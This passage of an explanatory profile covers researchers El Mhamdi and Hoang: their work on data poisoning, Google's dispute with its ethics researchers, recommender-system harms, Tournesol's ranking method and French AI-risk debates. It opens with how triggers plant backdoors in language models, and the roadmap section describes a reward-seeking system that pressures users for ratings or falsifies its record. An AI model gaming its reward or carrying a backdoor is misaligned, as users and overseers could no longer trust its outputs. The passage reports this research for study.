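In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always appear together, so Clarke and colleagues think the model links the behaviour to the task. They think clean examples of the same task, which lack the behaviour, lead the model to link it to the trigger instead. In mean estimation, by contrast, more honest users always reduce an attacker's influence. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, poisoned data they had made themselves and, in nearly all the language experiments, a low-compute form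 of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to the largest models.

Prevention matters more because poisoned models are hard to repair. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training text to neutralise poison, notes that nobody yet knows how to remove such backdoors effectively from a deployed model.

### The dispute with Google

Google had already clashed with its own researchers over large language models. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, left after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the models' risks. Kahn reported in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (2020) that research head Jeff Dean told staff the paper did not meet Google's standards, which Gebru and members of her team disputed. Dean also said she had resigned, but Vice reported that Gebru denied this and that her manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation.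 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021. Bengio resigned that April, as Grant, Eidelson and Bass reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (2021).

Hoang made a French video about the two dismissals. A user of the French site LinuxFr shared it on 23 February 2021, in a post titled *Google démantèle son éthique (et tout le monde s'en fout...)* (Space_e_man, 2021), or "Google is dismantling its ethics (and nobody cares...)". The accompanying description accuses Google of training algorithms on huge amounts of unsecured data and rushing them onto billions of phones without an audit. It also says the public, the media, the technology industry and academia had completely ignored the story. That was an exaggeration, since Kahn had reported in December that more than 5,300 people, including over 2,200 Google employees, had signed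 a letter protesting Gebru's treatment. Hoang and El Mhamdi later tried to support the complaint about unsecured data with theorems.

The New York Times reported that Google refused to allow the paper's publication in January 2022 and asked El Mhamdi for changes, and that he instead released it through École polytechnique. The paper's only account of this is a footnote that attributes a long delay to Google's approval system and explains it by one author's second affiliation. The footnote accompanies a passage about companies that tell their researchers to "strike a positive tone".

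The footnote gives no details of the changes Google wanted. El Mhamdi's charge of censorship would be much stronger if the reviewers asked the authors to remove warnings about Google's products than if they asked them to separate their theorems more clearly from their predictions, which would have been ordinary scientific criticism. The 2023 revision cannot settle the question because it discusses ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which had been released in January 2022, so Google must have reviewed a different text.

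## What do he and Lê Nguyên Hoang say about AI risk, and how does it fit French debates?

El Mhamdi and Hoang take the possibility of human-level AI seriously, but they argue that AI risk is urgent because of systems that billions of people already use, above all YouTube's recommender system. In French debates, this puts them closest to the critics of AI's present harms, although they borrow much of their vocabulary from researchers who worry about superintelligence.

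### The three theses of the book

In 2019, shortly before *Le Fabuleux Chantier* came out, El Mhamdi and Hoang posted a chapter-by-chapter summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The book argues that making AI beneficial is urgent, that it is a huge challenge, and that people with all sorts of talents should therefore get the best possible conditions to help. They call this last thesis the real goal of the book, and they want economists, psychologists, jurists and investors to contribute as well as mathematicians.

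Making AI safe is difficult partly because the most influential systems already exist and have owners. El Mhamdi and Hoang think making existing AIs beneficial is much harder than making new, beneficial ones. To switch off YouTube's recommender system, for example, someone would probably have to convince a large part of the company's board. They even argue that an off switch may be a security flaw, because a hacker or a drunk or blackmailed engineer could use it. This is in some tension with El Mhamdi's 2017 work on interrupting learning machines, although that work did not deal with who should control the switch.

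Another obstacle is that nobody takes responsibility for the problem. El Mhamdi told EPFL that computer scientists often leave ethical dilemmas to ethicists, who reply that these are questions for computer science.

### YouTube and the claim that AI "already kills"

El Mhamdi and Hoang thought the recommender systems of YouTube and Facebook were probably the most powerful AIs of the time. People watched over a billion hours of YouTube a day, an average of half an hour for each of its two billion users. El Mhamdi and Hoang also cited a figure that 70% of views follow a recommendation, which Hoang and colleagues trace to a January 2018 interview with Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. People would still find some of these videos without recommendations, so the system causes less than 70% of views.

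The book's most serious charge is that AI already kills people as a side effect of maximising attention. It argues that a system designed to maximise attention promotes whatever keeps people watching, which is often frightening or hateful material. More people then see this material, some of them act on it, and others die as a result. The book's two examples are the spread of anti-vaccination views and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar, whose army drove some 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017.

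Later evidence supports the Myanmar example better than the vaccine one, although it concerns Facebook rather than YouTube. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and contributed substantially to the atrocities against them. But the army also spread propaganda, and nobody knows how many people would have survived if Facebook had used a different algorithm.

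Allen, Watts and Rand estimated in *Science* in 2024 that vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered US users' intention to get a Covid vaccine by about 2.3 percentage points. Posts flagged as false lowered it by only 0.05 points. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate news stories about deaths soon after a vaccination. Hoang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a true story about a child who died some months after a vaccination can mislead people badly. However, the estimate measures the effect of seeing the posts, and users would have seen some of them without an algorithm.

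The evidence about YouTube's system is weaker. In a 2024 experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and let some of the accounts follow YouTube's recommendations. On average, those accounts were shown less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The experiment covered US politics rather than health, and it came after YouTube had cut its recommendations of conspiracy videos, an improvement that Hoang and colleagues acknowledged. They also conceded that misinformation spreads without recommender systems. *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about Covid-19, went viral on the video site Vimeo and through shared extracts, and raised more than 330,000 euros from the public.

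Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, audited YouTube with data from 22,722 volunteers, who had received 568 million recommendations. It concluded that YouTube's controls let people react to recommendations but not shape them. This supports the authors' complaint that users have little power over the system, but the audit did not examine deaths. Overall, the evidence better supports the claim that recommender systems have contributed to deaths, at least on Facebook, than the blunter claim that AI kills.

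The book's working title was nevertheless "AI kills", followed by "The fabulous enterprise to make it robustly beneficial". El Mhamdi and Hoang admitted that they meant "AI kills" as clickbait. They hoped that a wide audience would speed up discussion of AI ethics inside companies, and were confident that they could convince any calm person in a three-minute conversation that the title was apt. Forum readers objected that the title would politicise the subject, and that a quieter one would attract fewer but better-informed readers. One also complained that the pair personified AI, when it was only a function that makes predictions from data. El Mhamdi and Hoang dropped "AI kills" and told an objector that the comments had convinced them.

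### Recommendations as a public health tool

In their 2020 public-health paper, Hoang and colleagues argued that the influence that makes recommender systems dangerous could also make them useful. Health campaigns often fail because they send everyone the same message. In one trial, France's advice to eat five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate. In another experiment, 65% of teenagers who read about the social risks of obesity chose a healthy snack, compared with 55% of those who read about the health risks. A recommender system could test many such messages and learn which ones work for each viewer.

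The paper asks health agencies to publicly declare recommender systems a top priority, in the hope of pressuring the companies. It also warns that users may leave for less moderated sites if recommendations become dull. A greater danger is that a government or company could use the same methods to manipulate people, so it matters a great deal who chooses the system's goals and how.

### The roadmap

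In their book, El Mhamdi and Hoang say they want AI systems to learn from reliable data, protect privacy, withstand attackers and keep track of their own uncertainty. Large systems run on many machines, so they also need the Byzantine resilience that El Mhamdi studied in his thesis.

People must then agree on what the system should aim for. The authors propose voting and draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Such a vote can be biased because the participants are not typical of the population.

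Votes also record what people say they want, and the authors don't think an AI should simply pursue that. They distinguish preferences, which are what people want, from volitions, which are what they would want to want. For example, someone may click on angry videos every night and still wish they didn't. The authors favour "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that, roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. They admit that little research has been done on how to work this out. There is also a political risk, since whoever estimates people's volitions could overrule their stated wishes and claim to know them better.

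Finally, the system must not cheat. The authors expect influential AIs to rely on something like reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses the actions it expects to earn the most numerical reward over time. For example, a recommender system rewarded for high user satisfaction ratings could earn more by recommending better videos, but also by pressing users for high ratings or falsifying the record. Falsifying the record is called wireheading, and the authors compare it to taking drugs. They want rewards that would give an AI a reason to protect and even improve the mechanism that measures its success. They call this perhaps the most critical and most neglected challenge, but their summary doesn't explain how to achieve it.

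### Tournesol

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") puts part of the roadmap into practice. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said the project grew out of five years of discussions with colleagues at EPFL and his worries as a science YouTuber. He and some friends built the platform in their spare time and founded a nonprofit association in April 2021 to support it. El Mhamdi was one of many co-authors of its white paper, but Hoang leads the project and speaks for it.

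Contributors compare two videos at a time and indicate which is better on criteria such as reliability. In 2020, Hoang and colleagues had recommended comparisons because people find them more natural than ratings and tend to give too many items the top mark. They suggested the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores in much the same way as chess rankings. If video A has score a and video B has score b, then

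probability that a contributor prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The computer infers the scores that best explain a contributor's choices.

The next step is to combine the contributors' scores. In the method that Hoang, Faucon, Jungo and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, describe, the computer looks for individual and global scores that make this total as small as possible:

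misfit with the comparisons + λ × gaps between individual and global scores + ν × penalty on global scores

The first term keeps each contributor's scores close to their own comparisons. The second pulls the individual and global scores together, with a separate weight for each contributor and video. The third keeps the global scores from becoming extreme. A higher λ brings contributors' scores closer to the global scores, so the scores of someone who has compared only a few videos depend more on other contributors' comparisons.

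*Solidago* (2022, later revised) describes the newer system that Tournesol has used since September 2023. The system first estimates how far to trust each user, partly from other users' vouches, and converts this trust into voting rights. It then learns each user's scores, puts them on a common scale, combines them securely and converts the results into readable numbers. At the time of the revised paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11.

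These judgements probably come closer to people's volitions than watch time does, because contributors stop to consider which video is better. But they are still declared preferences, which the book had called an unsuitable basis for an AI's goals. The contributors are also volunteers, so Tournesol has the same sampling problem as the Moral Machine. *VentureBeat* noted that the scientific evidence on crowdsourced recommendations is mixed.

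The project is still active but small. Tournesol's Firefox extension had 1,707 users when it was updated on 7 May 2026. The project was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens" at the time. ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* put the Chrome version at about 3,000 users in early June, unchanged from the previous week. These figures exclude people who use only the website. Hoang and colleagues warned in 2020 that identifying good videos would achieve little unless the large platforms used the results. Viewers still have to install an extension to see Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube.

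The research may have a wider use, because developers also train chatbots on comparisons. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot, Hoang and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, 2025) studies methods in which people indicate which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. It starts from the strange finding that a model trained on a preference for response y over response z can become less likely to produce y. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a new comparison at least makes y more likely relative to z, although both can become less likely if z's likelihood falls more. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which cites this work and Tournesol, studies how to combine comparisons with direct ratings.

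### Human-level AI, and whether to slow down

El Mhamdi and Hoang argued that people should assign a probability of at least 1% to human-level AI by 2025, an estimate they called very conservative. They based it on surveys of experts, the record of past predictions and theoretical arguments. Because they expected such an AI to have far larger side effects than existing systems, they thought a 1% chance was enough reason to be extremely worried. An event with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen, so the passing of 2025 does not settle whether the estimate was reasonable. They also told readers that the case for urgency did not depend on the estimate, so that sceptics could accept the rest of the book.

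El Mhamdi made the same point on his own in his interview with EPFL. He said there was no need to invoke "far-fetched, sophisticated AI". People worry about an AI that nobody can switch off, he argued, but millions already can't turn off their smartphones because algorithms have learned to keep them attached. Hoang also started from existing systems in the abstract of a talk he gave alone, *The fabulous endeavor* (Hoang, 2020). The Swiss broadcast of April 2020 may have had a different emphasis, since the Avis d'experts summary says that both authors see the superintelligence that AI "will doubtless soon become" as a major issue.

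The two men later changed their view on restricting AI. In the book they argued that financial and political incentives made it impossible to slow AI progress much, and that the benefits for healthcare, energy and research were moral reasons to continue. They also thought that an inevitable race between developers ruled out very demanding constraints. A few years later, both signed the paper that called for a moratorium on deploying large models. The two positions are partly compatible, because the moratorium would leave research free. But a ban on selling the industry's main products is a very demanding constraint, and the race had intensified by then. Their theorems may explain the change. In 2019 they hoped to make influential systems safe, but by 2022 they had concluded that this was impossible for the largest models.

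El Mhamdi's known work from 2025 and 2026 is technical and doesn't show whether recent progress has made him more worried about superintelligence. Hoang has continued to write for the public without him. In 2024 Hoang published *La Dictature des algorithmes* ("the dictatorship of algorithms") with Jean-Lou Fourquet, and its arguments are not necessarily El Mhamdi's.

### Where this fits in French debates

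Two of the best-known French figures in AI dismiss fears of superintelligence. One of them, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and added that he was an atheist and so did not believe in it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*, pointed out that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which may have given him a motive to dismiss such fears. After a summit in India in February 2026, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* reported his view that such warnings are often "distraction tactics".

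AgoraVox's *Yann Le Cun* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, was executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence by September 2026. That November, a mathematician working with the AI model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, 2026).

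Neither man rebuts El Mhamdi's argument. El Mhamdi considers YouTube's recommender system dangerous even though it can't drive a car, and his argument doesn't depend on it being generally intelligent. He agrees with Mensch that distant scenarios are unnecessary, but he wants a moratorium, while Mensch wants light regulation.

Mensch and LeCun also advised the government as members of its Artificial Intelligence Commission. The commission's March 2024 report was mainly an investment plan and recommended spending about 5 billion euros a year for five years. Critics responded with a counter-report, but it is unconfirmed whether El Mhamdi or Hoang backed it. According to a parliamentary report that the Sénat published in late 2024, AI feeds "irrational anxieties" as much as excessive expectations.

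Others in France think superintelligence is close and dangerous. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an undated interview about the 2027 presidential election, the doctor and essayist Laurent Alexandre predicted that AI would surpass almost all humans in 2027. He thought it might govern better than politicians, but he also thought that giving it power would be extremely dangerous and that people should not let it improve itself without control. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) helped organise an international appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. El Mhamdi and Hoang share some of these concerns, such as the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals, but their proposals start with the systems already in use.

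Critics of present harms are more interested in work and power. *Here's what happens when you put a sociologist and a computer scientist* (casilli.fr, 2023) describes a July 2023 video discussion, "Artificial Intelligence: What Dangers?", in which the sociologist Antonio Casilli talked about job losses and AI's wider effects on the labour market. At a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale, members of parliament raised similar issues, including employment, the environment and the use of copyrighted works in training. El Mhamdi shares Casilli's focus on existing systems and powerful companies, but he mostly studies data poisoning.
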